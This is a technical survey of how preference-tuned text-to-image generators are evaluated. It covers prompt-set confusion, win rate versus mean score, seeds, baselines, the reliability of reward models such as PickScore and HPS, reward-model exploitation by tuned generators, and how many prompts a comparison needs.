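The name HPD v2 causes the most confusion because it can refer to either of two prompt sets. Wu and colleagues released a test split of 400 prompts and a benchmark of 3,200 prompts for scoring new generators. Cheng Xian and colleagues used the 400, while Lu and colleagues used the 3,200 and call them the HPD v2 test set. Lee and colleagues drew 500 prompts from the 3,200, taking 125 from each of the benchmark's four styles (animation, concept art, painting and photo). None of these tests use the human rankings that came with the 400 prompts, since those rankings cover only images from older generators.

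The effect is visible in the scores of untuned models. Lu and colleagues and Hu and colleagues both used PickScore to score images from the original Stable Diffusion 1.5. On the Pick-a-Pic test prompts, they got nearly the same mean, 20.66 and 20.68. On the prompts that each took from HPD v2 or HPS v2, they got 20.73 and 21.05. That gap of 0.32 is more than half the 0.57 points that Diffusion-DPO added to the same generator in Lu and colleagues' test. Different prompts are the most likely explanation, although the sampling settings may have differed too. Tuned models' mean scores are therefore not reliably comparable across papers, even when the papers name the same dataset, scorer and base model.

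Papers can also misdescribe the dataset. Lu and colleagues write that HPD v2 holds 25,205 prompts and 98,807 images collected from a Discord channel, but those figures belong to HPD v1. According to the HPS v2 paper, HPD v2 has more than four times as many prompts, taken from DiffusionDB and COCO. The mistaken description does suggest that 98,807 is the number of images in HPD v1, not the number of choices. The mistake doesn't change the test results of Lu and colleagues, who used the 3,200 benchmark prompts, but it could lead readers to think that those prompts came from Discord users. Lee and colleagues repeat an error from the HPS v2 abstract by counting images as image pairs.

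Papers also differ in how they use PartiPrompts. Lu and colleagues used all 1,632 prompts. Lee and colleagues sampled 500, with the same number from each subject category, so small categories have more influence than they do in the full set. Cheng Xian and colleagues write that they used the whole set, but their percentages fit 1,600 comparisons. For example, they report a win rate of 52.38%, which matches 838 wins out of 1,600, but no whole number of wins out of 1,632 rounds to that percentage. Leaving out 32 prompts would hardly affect the conclusions, but it would confuse anyone trying to reproduce the exact figures.

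An evaluator can avoid all of this by publishing the list of prompts.

### When win rate and mean score disagree

Most papers report both win rates and mean scores, and readers tend to treat them as two views of the same improvement. They can point in opposite directions. Suppose a tuned model gains 0.1 on nine prompts and loses 2.0 on a tenth. Its win rate is 90%, but its mean change is

(9 × 0.1 − 2.0) / 10 = −0.11.

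The win rate depends only on the direction of each change, while the mean also depends on its size. A model that slightly improves most images and occasionally ruins one would produce this pattern. The median change is +0.1, so reporting medians, as Lu and colleagues do alongside means, would not reveal the ruined image either.

If the scores are on a Bradley–Terry scale, a third way to summarize them is to average the predicted chance that people will choose the tuned image. A gain of 0.1 predicts a 52.5% chance, a loss of 2.0 predicts 11.9%, and the average over the ten prompts is 48.4%. The same reward model scores can therefore give a 90% win rate and predict that people would slightly prefer the base model. The two figures differ so much because the win rate counts a 52.5% chance as a full win.

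Real results show the same gap, but it is smaller. On the HPS v2 prompts, tuning by Lee and colleagues raised SDXL-Turbo's mean PickScore from 22.83 to 23.18, and the tuned model won 82.25% of comparisons. If the reported scores use PickScore's training scale, a gain of 0.35 implies that people would choose the tuned image only about 59% of the time.

The human study in the same paper found a much larger preference. Fifteen people rated images for 80 prompts from 1 to 5. In comparisons with the base model and two rivals, the tuned model won 76–84% on match to the prompt and 72–81% on looks. The raters were the authors' collaborators, lab members and friends. Whether PickScore or this group better predicts other people's choices is a separate question. The 82.25% figure is how often one scorer's number went up, not the share of people who would prefer the tuned model.

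Mean score and win rate can also rank methods differently. On the same prompts, a rival method, PSO, had a slightly higher mean PickScore than Lee and colleagues' method (23.22 against 23.18) but a lower win rate against the base model (77.70% against 82.25%). PSO probably improved fewer prompts, but by larger amounts. However, the 0.04 difference in means is too small to be strong evidence. Elsewhere in the paper, Lee and colleagues report a score of 23.13 for their own method at its default settings, which differs from 23.18 by 0.05.

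Hu and colleagues report conflicting results on how well images match their prompts. Their tuned SDXL beat the original on only 45.81% of PartiPrompts comparisons by CLIP score, yet its mean CLIP score was higher, 35.34 against 35.23. The model lost slightly more often than it won, but its wins were larger on average. The paper also averages the win rates from all five scorers, and the high average of 77.02% makes it easy to miss that the CLIP win rate is below 50%.

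Having both the mean score and the win rate also helps readers catch errors. In Hu and colleagues' Pick-a-Pic results, the original SDXL has a mean HPS v2 score of 22.71, while a version fine-tuned on preferred images has 27.46. Such a large improvement is hard to reconcile with the fine-tuned version winning only 38% of comparisons on the same scorer. The 22.71 is probably a misprint for 27.71, since the original SDXL scored 28.00 and 28.18 on the other two prompt sets.

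### Shared seeds

When the base and tuned models start from the same seed, and so the same noise, they often produce images with a similar composition, so the comparison is mostly between two versions of one picture. With different seeds, one model's image may be better only because its starting noise was more favorable. Cheng Xian and colleagues fixed the seed. Lee and colleagues generated images from four seeds but do not say whether both models used the same four.

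Shared seeds make the average gain more precise, and they also change the win rate itself. Suppose that, for one prompt, each model's scores vary from seed to seed with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that tuning adds 0.2 on average. The standard deviation of the difference between two images is

√(0.5² + 0.5² − 2 × r × 0.5 × 0.5),

where r is the correlation between the two models' scores. With unrelated seeds r is 0, and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.71. If the scores follow a bell curve, the tuned model wins 61% of the time. With shared seeds r might be 0.8. The standard deviation then falls to 0.32 and the win rate rises to 74%. The mean gain is 0.2 in both cases, and neither model has changed.

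Both win rates are legitimate. The one with shared seeds estimates how often tuning improves a given image, while the other estimates how often a random image from the tuned model beats a random image from the base model, which is closer to what someone choosing between two image services would experience. If a paper doesn't specify which it measured, readers can't tell how to interpret a gap of this size.

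### Guidance scale and sampling steps

Evaluators normally give both models the same sampling settings. Lu and colleagues used a guidance scale of 7.5 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 5 for SDXL, and Cheng Xian and colleagues used 7.5 with 50 sampling steps. Equal settings can still favour one model. Because Pick-a-Pic's users tended to prefer images made with the higher guidance scale, a model tuned on their choices may learn to produce at a guidance scale of 5 roughly what its base model would produce at a higher one. Raising the base model's guidance scale would then give part of the same improvement without any training. The fairest comparison uses each model's own best setting, which an evaluator can find by trying a few values on separate prompts.

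The number of sampling steps can affect the score as much as the tuning does. On PartiPrompts, Lee and colleagues raised SDXL-Turbo's mean PickScore from 22.78 to 22.92 by tuning it. Giving the tuned model two sampling steps instead of one raised the score to 23.07, a gain of 0.15 compared with 0.14 from tuning. The extra step added almost nothing on the other two prompt sets. But on PartiPrompts, comparing the tuned model at two steps with the base model at one would have made the effect of tuning look about twice as large as it was.

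### Choosing the checkpoint

Training produces a series of saved models, or checkpoints, and someone has to choose which one to test. If the choice depends on the test results, the reported win rate will be too high. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good, and the measured win rate of each has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest-scoring one will, on average, look about 3 points better than it is. Errors for neighbouring checkpoints on the same prompts are usually related, which reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

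Cheng Xian and colleagues chose their checkpoint on 500 prompts from a different dataset, so the choice did not depend on how well each checkpoint happened to do on the test prompts. But they used four metrics of the kind they later used in the test, so the choice could still favour a checkpoint that happens to suit those scorers. Hu and colleagues had more overlap, because they used the same five scorers to rank the training images and to judge the result. Hu and colleagues' win rates show that the training reached its target, but testing whether the images improved in other ways would require a scorer that was not used in training.

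The choice of checkpoint matters less when performance levels off. In Lee and colleagues' training curves, PickScore rose within the first 150 steps and then stayed steady, so any later checkpoint would have given a similar result. Publishing such a curve is a simple way to show that the reported result does not depend on a lucky choice of checkpoint.

### The strength of the baseline

The choice of comparison model can affect a win rate more than any of these settings. Lu and colleagues compared their tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with four other models on the 3,200 prompts. By HPS score, it won 90.22% of comparisons against the original model, 84.06% against Diffusion-DPO, 60.94% against Diffusion-KTO (a method that learns from images marked individually as good or bad), and 58.91% against plain fine-tuning on the preferred images.

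The last figure is the most informative, because the tuned model started from a version already fine-tuned on preferred images. The median HPS score was 26.65 for the original model, 28.03 after fine-tuning alone and 28.52 for the final model. About three quarters of the total gain therefore came from fine-tuning, which did not use the rejected images. When Lu and colleagues started from the original model instead, their method still reached 28.24, so it can produce most of the gain by itself. Even so, the 90.22% is a poor measure of what the new method adds, because fine-tuning is much simpler and achieves nearly the same improvement.

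The same baseline can be strong for one generator and weak for another. Fine-tuning SDXL on preferred images made it worse than the original. Lu and colleagues attribute this to Pick-a-Pic images being lower quality than SDXL's own. Their tuned SDXL won 89.91% of comparisons against this fine-tuned baseline, 85.38% against the original, and 65.81% against Diffusion-DPO, the strongest rival in that test.

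Baselines that use the same named method can differ greatly in strength. The main training data of Cheng Xian and colleagues has only one image per caption, so they had to generate the rejected images to train Diffusion-DPO, and they tried three ways of doing so. On the 400 HPD v2 prompts, judged by HPS v2 score, the resulting models beat the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 76.5%, 59.0% and 54.75% of comparisons. Their own version of DPO reached 79.0%. The main results include only the 59.0% baseline, which gives the new method a lead of 20 points, but its lead over the strongest baseline, reported in the appendix, is 2.5 points. They chose the 59.0% baseline because its rejected images came from the same altered captions and the same fine-tuned generator as their own method. This is a reasonable way to isolate the training objective, but it is less suitable for deciding which method to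 use.

For models trained on Pick-a-Pic, they took the competing models' win rates from an earlier paper, so any difference between the two papers in seeds, sampling code or scorer version also affects the comparison. On the Pick-a-Pic test prompts, the copied PickScore win rate for Diffusion-DPO is 71.6% and their own is 70.6%. The difference is five prompts out of 500, which a change of seed could easily produce.

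## When a reward model does the judging

Reward models made nearly all the comparisons in these tests, so a reported win rate is only as reliable as their predictions of what people would choose. Those predictions are fairly accurate for images from ordinary generators. But tuning pushes a generator towards images that score highly, and the evidence that reward models judge such images correctly is much weaker.

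### How PickScore and HPS v2 score an image

PickScore and HPS v2 both start from the same large version of CLIP. It has one encoder for text and one for images, and each turns its input into a long list of numbers. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives a similarity, which CLIP's original training made high for images and their own captions. The score is this similarity times a learned constant, T:

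score = (text numbers · image numbers) × T

At this stage the score only measures how well the image fits the text. Kirstain and colleagues and Wu and colleagues turned it into a measure of preference by training CLIP further on preference pairs. For each pair, the model scores both images and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

p₁ = e^(score₁) / (e^(score₁) + e^(score₂))

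With two images, this is equivalent to the Bradley–Terry formula. The training loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the recorded label. Suppose two images of a stork playing a violin score 22.3 and 21.9. The softmax gives them probabilities of 60% and 40%. The loss is 0.51 if the user chose the first image, 0.91 if the user chose the second, and 0.02 for a tie, where the target is an even split.

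Both teams trained for 4,000 steps with 128 pairs per step, or 512,000 pairs in total, which is less than one pass through either dataset. The two reward models share a starting network, a loss and a training length, and differ mainly in whose preferences they learned. Training PickScore took under an hour on eight GPUs.

### Accuracy on unseen pairs

The table gives the percentage of human choices that each scorer predicted correctly. The Pick-a-Pic figures come from Kirstain and colleagues and the rest from Wu and colleagues.

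| Scorer | Pick-a-Pic test | HPD v2 test | ImageReward test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | 60.8 | 65.1 | 57.1 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 56.8 | 76.8 | 57.4 |
| ImageReward | 61.1 | 74.0 | 65.1 |
| HPS v1 | 66.7 | 77.6 | 61.2 |
| PickScore | 70.5 | 79.8 | 62.9 |
| HPS v2 | – | 83.3 | 65.7 |
| One person | 68.0 | 78.1 | 65.3 |

Random guessing gets 56.8% on Pick-a-Pic, not 50%, because of the half points for ties. A scorer that labeled every pair a tie would get full marks on the real ties and half marks on everything else. If 68 of the 500 test labels were ties, it would score (68 + 432 × 0.5) / 500, which is exactly 56.8%. That is probably where the figure comes from, and it would also explain why the aesthetic predictor, which rates an image without using the prompt, also scores 56.8%.

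Each reward model predicts a tie when its two probabilities differ by less than a threshold. Kirstain and colleagues chose the threshold that worked best for each model on the validation pairs. The human annotators could also declare ties, but nobody adjusted their use of ties to suit the scoring rule. This difference may account for part of PickScore's 2.5-point lead over the annotators, which amounts to only about 12 of the 500 pairs.

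Like these outsiders, PickScore had only the prompt to indicate what the user had in mind, but it also had the advantage of having learned from hundreds of thousands of choices what the app's users usually pick. Its "superhuman" accuracy doesn't mean that it judges images better than the people who wrote the prompts.

HPD v2 is a fairly demanding test for PickScore, which scores 79.8% on it, because PickScore was trained on choices made by different people about images from mostly different generators. HPS v2's 83.3% is less reliable because Wu and colleagues used an automatic search to choose the training settings that gave the best accuracy on the same test set. On the ImageReward test set, HPS v2 leads PickScore by 2.8 points and ImageReward's own model by only 0.6.

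The aesthetic predictor matched 76.8% of human choices on HPD v2 without using the prompts, almost as often as one person matched another. High accuracy on HPD v2 is therefore weak evidence that a scorer measures whether an image follows its prompt. The test's many pairs from models of unequal quality also raise a scorer's accuracy. People agreed on 92.2% of pairs from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the much weaker GLIDE, but on only 65.2% of pairs from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0. The gap between a tuned model and its base is usually more like the one between the two Stable Diffusion versions.

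### Ranking whole models

A scorer that is often wrong about single pairs can still rank models correctly, because unrelated errors cancel out over many prompts. To test PickScore's rankings, Kirstain and colleagues took about 14,000 user choices on the Pick-a-Pic test prompts and calculated Elo ratings for 45 model configurations. They then recalculated the ratings using each scorer's predictions instead of the users' choices. The correlation with the user-based ratings was 0.790 for PickScore, 0.670 for HPS v1, 0.492 for ImageReward and 0.313 for plain CLIP.

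In a second test, annotators ranked images from nine configurations for 100 COCO captions. PickScore's win rates correlated with the annotators' at 0.917. With only nine points, the 95% interval for that correlation runs from about 0.65 to 0.98, even assuming the configurations are independent.

The configurations are far from independent. The 45 came from four underlying models run at many guidance scales, and the nine came from three models at guidance scales of 3, 6 and 9. Higher guidance tends to give more vivid images, which people usually like, so much of a scorer's correlation could come from favoring vividness.

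The results for Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), an older measure of how closely a set of generated images resembles a set of real ones, support this explanation. FID's rankings had a correlation of −0.900 with the annotators', although one would expect no relationship because FID doesn't use the prompts. Kirstain and colleagues suggest that high guidance made the images more attractive but less like ordinary photographs. If so, guidance scale drove much of both correlations, and neither is strong evidence about differences between models at the same guidance scale.

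### Why optimization exposes errors

None of these configurations had been tuned to raise PickScore. That is a serious gap in the evidence, because choosing images by their score also favors images that the scorer rates too highly.

Suppose a generator makes 100 images for a prompt. Their true quality varies with a standard deviation of 1, and the scorer adds an independent error with the same standard deviation. The correlation between score and quality is then fairly high, at 0.71. The top-scoring image will on average score 3.5 above the mean, but only half of that, about 1.8, comes from higher quality, and the other half is scorer error. A test on randomly chosen images would not reveal this bias, because their average error is zero.

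Choosing the best of 100 images is a mild form of optimization, and people seem to prefer the results. In another experiment, Kirstain and colleagues used PickScore to choose from 100 images per prompt, made with five seeds and 20 wordings of the prompt. Annotators preferred its choice to a random image from the original wording in 71.4% of comparisons, and to CLIP's choice in 71.3%. But all the candidates came from an untuned generator. Reinforcement learning can go further and change the generator until it makes images that the base model would almost never have made, and the scorer's errors on those images may be much larger.

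### Tuning and testing on the same preferences

In the most common test in this literature, researchers tune a generator on Pick-a-Pic, use it to generate images for held-out Pick-a-Pic prompts, and score those images with PickScore. A good result shows that the generator learned something that generalizes to new prompts. However, PickScore was also trained on Pick-a-Pic, so its scores aren't an independent judgment of the images.

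PickScore and the tuned generator were trained on largely the same human choices between images. Diffusion-DPO also uses the same kind of loss as PickScore, with differences in prediction error in place of scores. If users tended to choose saturated colours and overlook badly drawn hands, the generator would learn to produce such images and PickScore would learn to reward them. The win rate would then rise even if people who looked carefully did not prefer the result.

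Tuning with PickScore as the reward is even more circular, because the generator then trains on the score itself. *Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban et al.) criticizes the common practice of measuring progress with the same family of rewards used in training.

### Reward hacking in Janus-Pro

The January 2026 study by Hong and colleagues gives the most detailed account of how other scores change while one is being optimized. They tuned the one-billion- and seven-billion-parameter versions of Janus-Pro with reinforcement learning for about 3,000 steps. Janus-Pro is an autoregressive generator, which builds an image piece by piece in sequence, much as a language model writes text. The speed and form of its failures may not carry over exactly to diffusion models.

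They compared three rewards and one combination. HPS (version 2) estimated human preference. Grounding DINO, an object detector, checked whether the requested objects were present. ORM, a fine-tuned vision-language model, judged whether the image matched the prompt.

| Reward used in training | Scores that rose | Scores that fell | Typical images |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | HPS, aesthetic score | Grounding DINO, ORM | Vivid, often oversaturated |
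| Grounding DINO | Grounding DINO | HPS, aesthetic score, DeQA | Simple scenes centred on objects |
| ORM | ORM | HPS, aesthetic score, DeQA | Simple scenes centred on objects |
| HPS + Grounding DINO | Both, more moderately | No clear collapse | Still saturated and unrealistic |

PickScore, UnifiedReward (a general quality scorer) and VQAScore (a measure of how well an image matches its prompt) did not rise consistently under any of these rewards. The HPS run became very unstable, and Hong and colleagues plotted only its first 1,200 steps because the scores began to collapse soon afterwards.

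All four rewards led to images with structural faults, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. To test whether the scorers could detect these faults, the team assembled 202 pairs, each with one clean image and one that people had marked as faulty. A scorer received one point for rating the clean image higher and half a point for a tie.

| Scorer | Clean image higher | Tie | Faulty image higher | Accuracy |
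|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |

HPS's 53% on 202 pairs has a margin of error of about seven points, so it is indistinguishable from chance. The aesthetic score did worse than chance. When UnifiedReward scored the two images differently, it was right in 86 of 110 cases, but it gave both images the same score in almost half the pairs. The test didn't include PickScore.

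HPS can be 83.3% accurate on HPD v2 and 53% accurate on these pairs because the HPD v2 pairs differ in many ways that affect their appeal, while these pairs differ only in a fault that barely affects the HPS score. A generator can therefore raise its HPS score by producing richer colours, with almost no penalty for malformed objects.

The study is less conclusive about whether tuning on HPS made the images worse overall. On WISE, a benchmark that uses GPT-4o as the judge, the HPS run raised the smaller model's overall score from 0.278 to 0.359 and improved both realism and aesthetics. The larger model's overall score fell from 0.469 to 0.451 and its realism score from 0.547 to 0.475, while its aesthetics score rose. A weak generator may have enough real faults that even a flawed reward improves it, while a stronger one may have less room to improve and more quality to lose. Settling this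 would require human comparisons of the tuned and untuned models.

### An early case with CLIP

Reward hacking predates preference tuning. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Otani, Togashi and colleagues, 2023) compared four generators with real photographs on 1,000 COCO captions. One generator, LAFITE, had been trained with CLIP similarity as part of its loss. Its images averaged a CLIP score of 0.82, compared with 0.76 for the photographs the captions described.

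People strongly disagreed with the score. On a five-point scale, they gave LAFITE's images 3.73 for match to the caption and 1.77 for realism, compared with 4.78 and 4.49 for the photographs. The CLIP loss may still have helped, since LAFITE came second among the four generators for match to the caption, but the score greatly exaggerated how much it helped.

Stable Diffusion also outscored the photographs, with a CLIP score of 0.78, although Otani and colleagues note that it had not been optimized in this way. Outscoring real photographs therefore does not prove reward hacking, but it does show that the score no longer separates good images from better ones at that level, so further gains are hard to interpret.

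### Loss of diversity

A tuned generator can also produce good images that are all much alike. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, explain why reinforcement learning encourages this even if the reward model is perfect. When training includes a penalty for moving away from the base model, the ideal tuned model generates each image with a probability proportional to

(probability under the base model) × e^(score / β),

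where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the base model is equally likely to make two images, whose scores differ by 0.4. With β = 1, the tuned model makes the better one about 1.5 times as often. With β = 0.1 it does so about 55 times as often, and the other image almost disappears. As β approaches zero, only the highest-scoring image remains.

Liu and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and measured diversity with the Vendi score, which is roughly the number of clearly different images in a set. In the table, the KL penalty is the penalty for moving away from the base model.

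| Generator and reward | Base model | Tuned | Tuned with KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, PickScore | 79.0 | 36.9 | 43.7 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, HPS v2 | 79.0 | 40.8 | 44.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, PickScore | 72.7 | 36.2 | 39.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, HPS v2 | 72.7 | 33.8 | 35.7 |

Tuning roughly halved diversity in every case, and the penalty recovered only a small part of the loss. A method that Liu and colleagues designed to reward variety reached much higher PickScore rewards on Stable Diffusion 1.5, but its Vendi score was only 44.9.

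Some of the lost variety may be harmless, since a base model's varied output includes failures. But a standard win rate doesn't show whether tuning removed failures or good alternatives. Because it compares single images, a generator that makes the same attractive portrait for every seed can win every time. Someone who asks an image service for four options would notice the repetition immediately, but an evaluator has to generate several images per prompt and compare them with one another to detect it.

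### Testing with a held-out reward model

The simplest remedy for circularity is to judge the images with a reward model that wasn't used to tune the model, choose its training data or select the checkpoint. In *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization*, Han, Liao and colleagues (2026) show what such a judge can reveal. They used FlowDPO, a close relative of Diffusion-DPO, to tune Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium directly on preference pairs selected for accurate text in images.

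At a guidance scale of 4.5, text accuracy rose from 0.59 to 0.70. But anyone who measured only text accuracy would have missed that HPS v3 fell from 8.68 to 6.83 and that GenEval, which checks for requested objects and their attributes, fell from 0.63 to 0.46.

The same experiment shows that a held-out result can depend on the guidance scale and the metric. At a guidance scale of 2, tuning raised text accuracy from 0.36 to 0.93 and HPS v3 from 5.38 to 7.18, but lowered GenEval slightly, from 0.53 to 0.49. An evaluator who tested only at this setting, and only with HPS v3, would have concluded that tuning improved the images in general. But the tuned model's 7.18 was below the 8.68 that the base model reached at its better guidance scale.

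Han and colleagues also used a toy problem in which the right answer is known. Their generator learned to place points on a curved surface, and the preference pairs favoured two of its bumps. After FlowDPO with a weak constraint, 92% of the points were in the preferred regions, ignoring height, but none were on the surface. Simply training on the preferred examples put 93.6% in the preferred regions and kept 88.3% of all points on the surface. FlowDPO failed even though there was no reward model in the training loop, so models trained directly on pairs still need a held-out test.

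They argue that a similar drift can be hard to see with a reward such as PickScore. PickScore rewards the look of the whole image, so a generator can move away from what it learned in its original training and still produce attractive pictures. A reward for legible text doesn't cover the rest of the picture, so damage there is easy to see.

A held-out scorer also has to be different enough from the training reward. In the Janus-Pro experiment, the aesthetic score rose along with HPS, but PickScore did not. An evaluator who had tuned on HPS and held out only the aesthetic score would have reported an improvement on an independent measure.

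### Combining several rewards

Another remedy is to tune against several reward models at once, so that an image has to satisfy all of them. In the earlier example with 100 images, suppose two scorers have independent errors of the same size and the image with the highest average score is picked. Its expected quality rises from 1.8 to 2.0, and the error in its favour falls from 1.8 to 1.0. Most of the benefit comes from the scorers making different mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, quality reaches only 1.9 and the error is still 1.4.

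Results on FLUX.2-dev fit this. Ban and colleagues tuned it with an existing recipe that combines PickScore, HPS v2 and a CLIP score, with extra rewards for objects and text at two of its five stages. An AI judge preferred the tuned model to the base model in only 29.0% of comparisons, and a second judge in 39.6%. Their run with PickScore alone did better, at 46.1% and 51.7%. The recipes differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using an ensemble, but adding two more CLIP-based scorers didn't stop the tuned model from losing to the base model.

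Combining a preference score with a different kind of reward has worked better. In *Arena-T2I Hard*, Ban and colleagues tuned FLUX.1-dev on PickScore and a checklist of the prompt's requirements. They standardized each reward before adding the two, because otherwise almost every comparison would depend on the reward with the larger spread. PickScore rose by 3.5% and the checklist score by 10.5%, while tuning on either reward alone lowered the other. Because both measures were training targets, these gains show that the two goals are compatible, but not that people prefer the images.

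### Newer scorers and benchmarks for them

CLIP compresses an image and a prompt separately and compares them only at the end, which makes it poor at checking details such as which object is on the left. Newer scorers such as HPS v3 use vision-language models, which process the prompt and image together.

HPS v3 can still be exploited. When Ban and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on HPS v3 alone, the HPS v3 score rose by about 33% in 1,000 steps, while the share of prompt requirements that the images met fell by about 14%. The 33% isn't meaningful in itself, because a preference score has no fixed zero. The fall in faithfulness to the prompt is easier to interpret, and it happened even though HPS v3's training labels covered faithfulness as well as looks.

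More data and a larger model don't solve the problem by themselves either. Arena's reward model has 27 billion parameters and learned from about five million votes. Ban and colleagues used it to tune Ideogram-4, adding only a reward for rendering text correctly. An AI judge preferred the tuned images to the base model's in 26.6% of comparisons, and a second judge did in 28.5%.

Benchmarks of reward models, such as Multimodal RewardBench 2, can help an evaluator choose a scorer. They test many scorers on the same comparisons, which avoids the mismatched datasets and tie rules that make published accuracies hard to compare. But a good result on a fixed set of images has the same limitation as PickScore's 70.5%, because nobody has optimized those images against the scorer being tested. A more relevant benchmark for tuning would include images from generators tuned against each scorer, with new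 human labels.

### Rubric rewards

A rubric reward uses a checklist of yes-or-no questions, like the one in *Arena-T2I Hard*, as a training signal. For their work on FLUX.2-dev, Ban and colleagues used about 18 questions per prompt, and the reward was the share that a vision-language model answered with yes. The questions depend on one another, so if the image has no cat, "Is the cat black?" automatically counts as a no.

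Such answers are easier to check than an overall preference. In *Arena-T2I Hard*, Ban and colleagues had a person answer 1,810 questions about images from 100 prompts, and the model they chose for training gave the same answer as the person on 91.9% of them. With about 18 questions per image, the two still disagree on one or two for a typical image. The images came from an untuned generator, so this agreement rate may not hold once a generator has learned to exploit the questions.

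Generators learn to exploit the rewards they are tuned on. FLUX.2-dev won only 36.6% of AI-judged comparisons with its base model when it was tuned on a checklist of yes-or-no questions alone. Adding a preference reward raised the win rate to 58.9%, but the model sometimes inserted extra objects that would secure a yes. For example, one prompt asked for children's toys to appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, and the tuned model also put a solid wooden horse on the table. Ban and colleagues then added questions about unwanted content, but only for prompts that left little room for invention, and the win rate rose to 64.2%.

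They also examined 205 of this model's failures and found two recurring exploits: unrequested garbled text, and photographic realism in place of a requested drawing style. Giving the generator a bonus for avoiding these exploits gave a win rate of only 52.6%. Cancelling any positive preference reward when an exploit appeared gave 63.5%. This was no better overall than using no exploit detectors, although the model lost on different prompts. Such detectors also cannot catch faults that nobody has noticed yet.

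Human votes support the combined approach. The version without exploit detectors scored 1190 on Arena's leaderboard and its base scored 1133, a difference that predicts people would choose the tuned version about 58% of the time. The two AI judges had put its win rate at 64.2% and 56.1%. Both correctly favored it over the base, but their estimates differed by 8.1 percentage points, which is as large as many of the improvements that tuning papers report.

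### Errors that held-out scorers may share

In the earlier example, the highest-scoring of the 100 images had about 1.8 of real quality and 1.8 of error in its favour. A held-out scorer whose errors are independent of the first scorer's would score it 1.8 on average. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the held-out scorer would score it 2.7 on average, about 50% too high. That is more accurate than the original 3.5, but still biased towards the tuned model.

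Such correlations are likely. PickScore and HPS v2 began as the same CLIP network, so both have difficulty recovering anything that CLIP's image encoder discards. Both were trained on many images from Stable Diffusion models, and neither was trained on images from a generator tuned against it. HPS v3 uses a model from the Qwen family instead of CLIP, but so does Arena's reward model, and Ban and colleagues use a Qwen model to answer their rubric questions. If a team tunes with one of these models and tests with another, the two have different training data but may share some blind spots. Using a judge from a different family, as Ban and colleagues did with GPT-5.4, reduces that risk.

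Changing the network doesn't remove errors that come from the votes. If most people choose quickly and miss an extra finger, every scorer trained on those choices will hardly penalize extra fingers. The scorers could then give similar scores, and even predict new quick votes accurately, while overrating images that a careful viewer would reject.

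## How many prompts a comparison needs

Even a judge that always picked the image people prefer would give a different win rate on a different list of prompts. Tuning may make a model better at portraits and worse at street signs, so its win rate depends partly on how many of each are on the list. Statistics can estimate how much of a result could be due to chance in which prompts were chosen, provided the prompts resemble a random sample of those the claim is about. If they don't, adding more prompts of the same kind narrows the margin of error without correcting the bias.

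### The margin of error on a win rate

In the simplest test, each model makes one image per prompt, a judge picks one of the two, and there are no ties. Each prompt scores 1 if the tuned model wins and 0 if it loses. If the true win rate is p, the variance of a single score is

p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × p² = p(1 − p).

Averaging n independent scores divides the variance by n. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the observed and true win rates, is the square root of the result:

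standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

An observed 60% on 100 prompts has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) = 0.049, or 4.9 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from 50.4% to 69.6%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the same formula for language models marked right or wrong on each question, and recommends reporting the standard error and the number of questions beside every score.

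| Prompts | Margin on an observed 60% | Smallest true win rate a test will usually detect |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±13.6 points | 70% |
| 100 | ±9.6 | 64% |
| 200 | ±6.8 | 60% |
| 500 (Pick-a-Pic test set) | ±4.3 | 56% |
| 1,632 (PartiPrompts) | ±2.4 | 53.5% |
| 3,200 (HPS v2 benchmark) | ±1.7 | 52.5% |

Halving the margin takes four times as many prompts.

### Prompts needed to detect an improvement

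The last column of the table depends on power, the chance that a test detects a real difference. Researchers usually aim for 80% power and accept a 5% risk of a false positive. With 195 prompts, an observed win rate has to be above about 57% to differ significantly from 50%. If the true win rate is 60%, the standard error is 3.5 points, and about 80% of tests will give a result above 57%.

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a general formula for the number of judgments:

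n ≈ (1.96 + z)² / (4δ²)

Here δ is the distance of the true win rate from one half, and z is 0.84 for 80% power or 1.28 for 90%.

| True win rate | Prompts for 80% power | Prompts for 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | about 195 | about 265 |
| 55% | about 780 | about 1,050 |
| 53% | about 2,180 | about 2,920 |

Turned round, the formula says that n prompts will usually detect a true win rate of about 50 + 140/√n percent.

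With only 100 prompts, a true win rate of 55% has about a 17% chance of producing a significant result. Lee stresses that an inconclusive test is therefore not evidence that two models are equal. A significant result in the tuned model's favour requires an observed win rate of about 60% or more on 100 prompts, so it overstates a true 55% by roughly five points or more.

To show that two models are nearly equal, an evaluation needs a tolerance chosen in advance and a confidence interval for the win rate that fits inside it. A tolerance of 47% to 53% requires about 1,070 prompts, even if the observed win rate is exactly 50%.

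Lee suggests running a pilot with 30 to 100 judgments and putting its win rate into the formula. In one example, a pilot win rate of 56% from 50 judgments implies that the full study needs about 731 judgments. But the pilot's margin of error is about 14 points, so the true win rate could be 70%, which would need fewer than 70 judgments, or it could be below 50%. Basing the sample size on the smallest improvement that would matter is safer, and the pilot can be used to find large effects and faults in the procedure.

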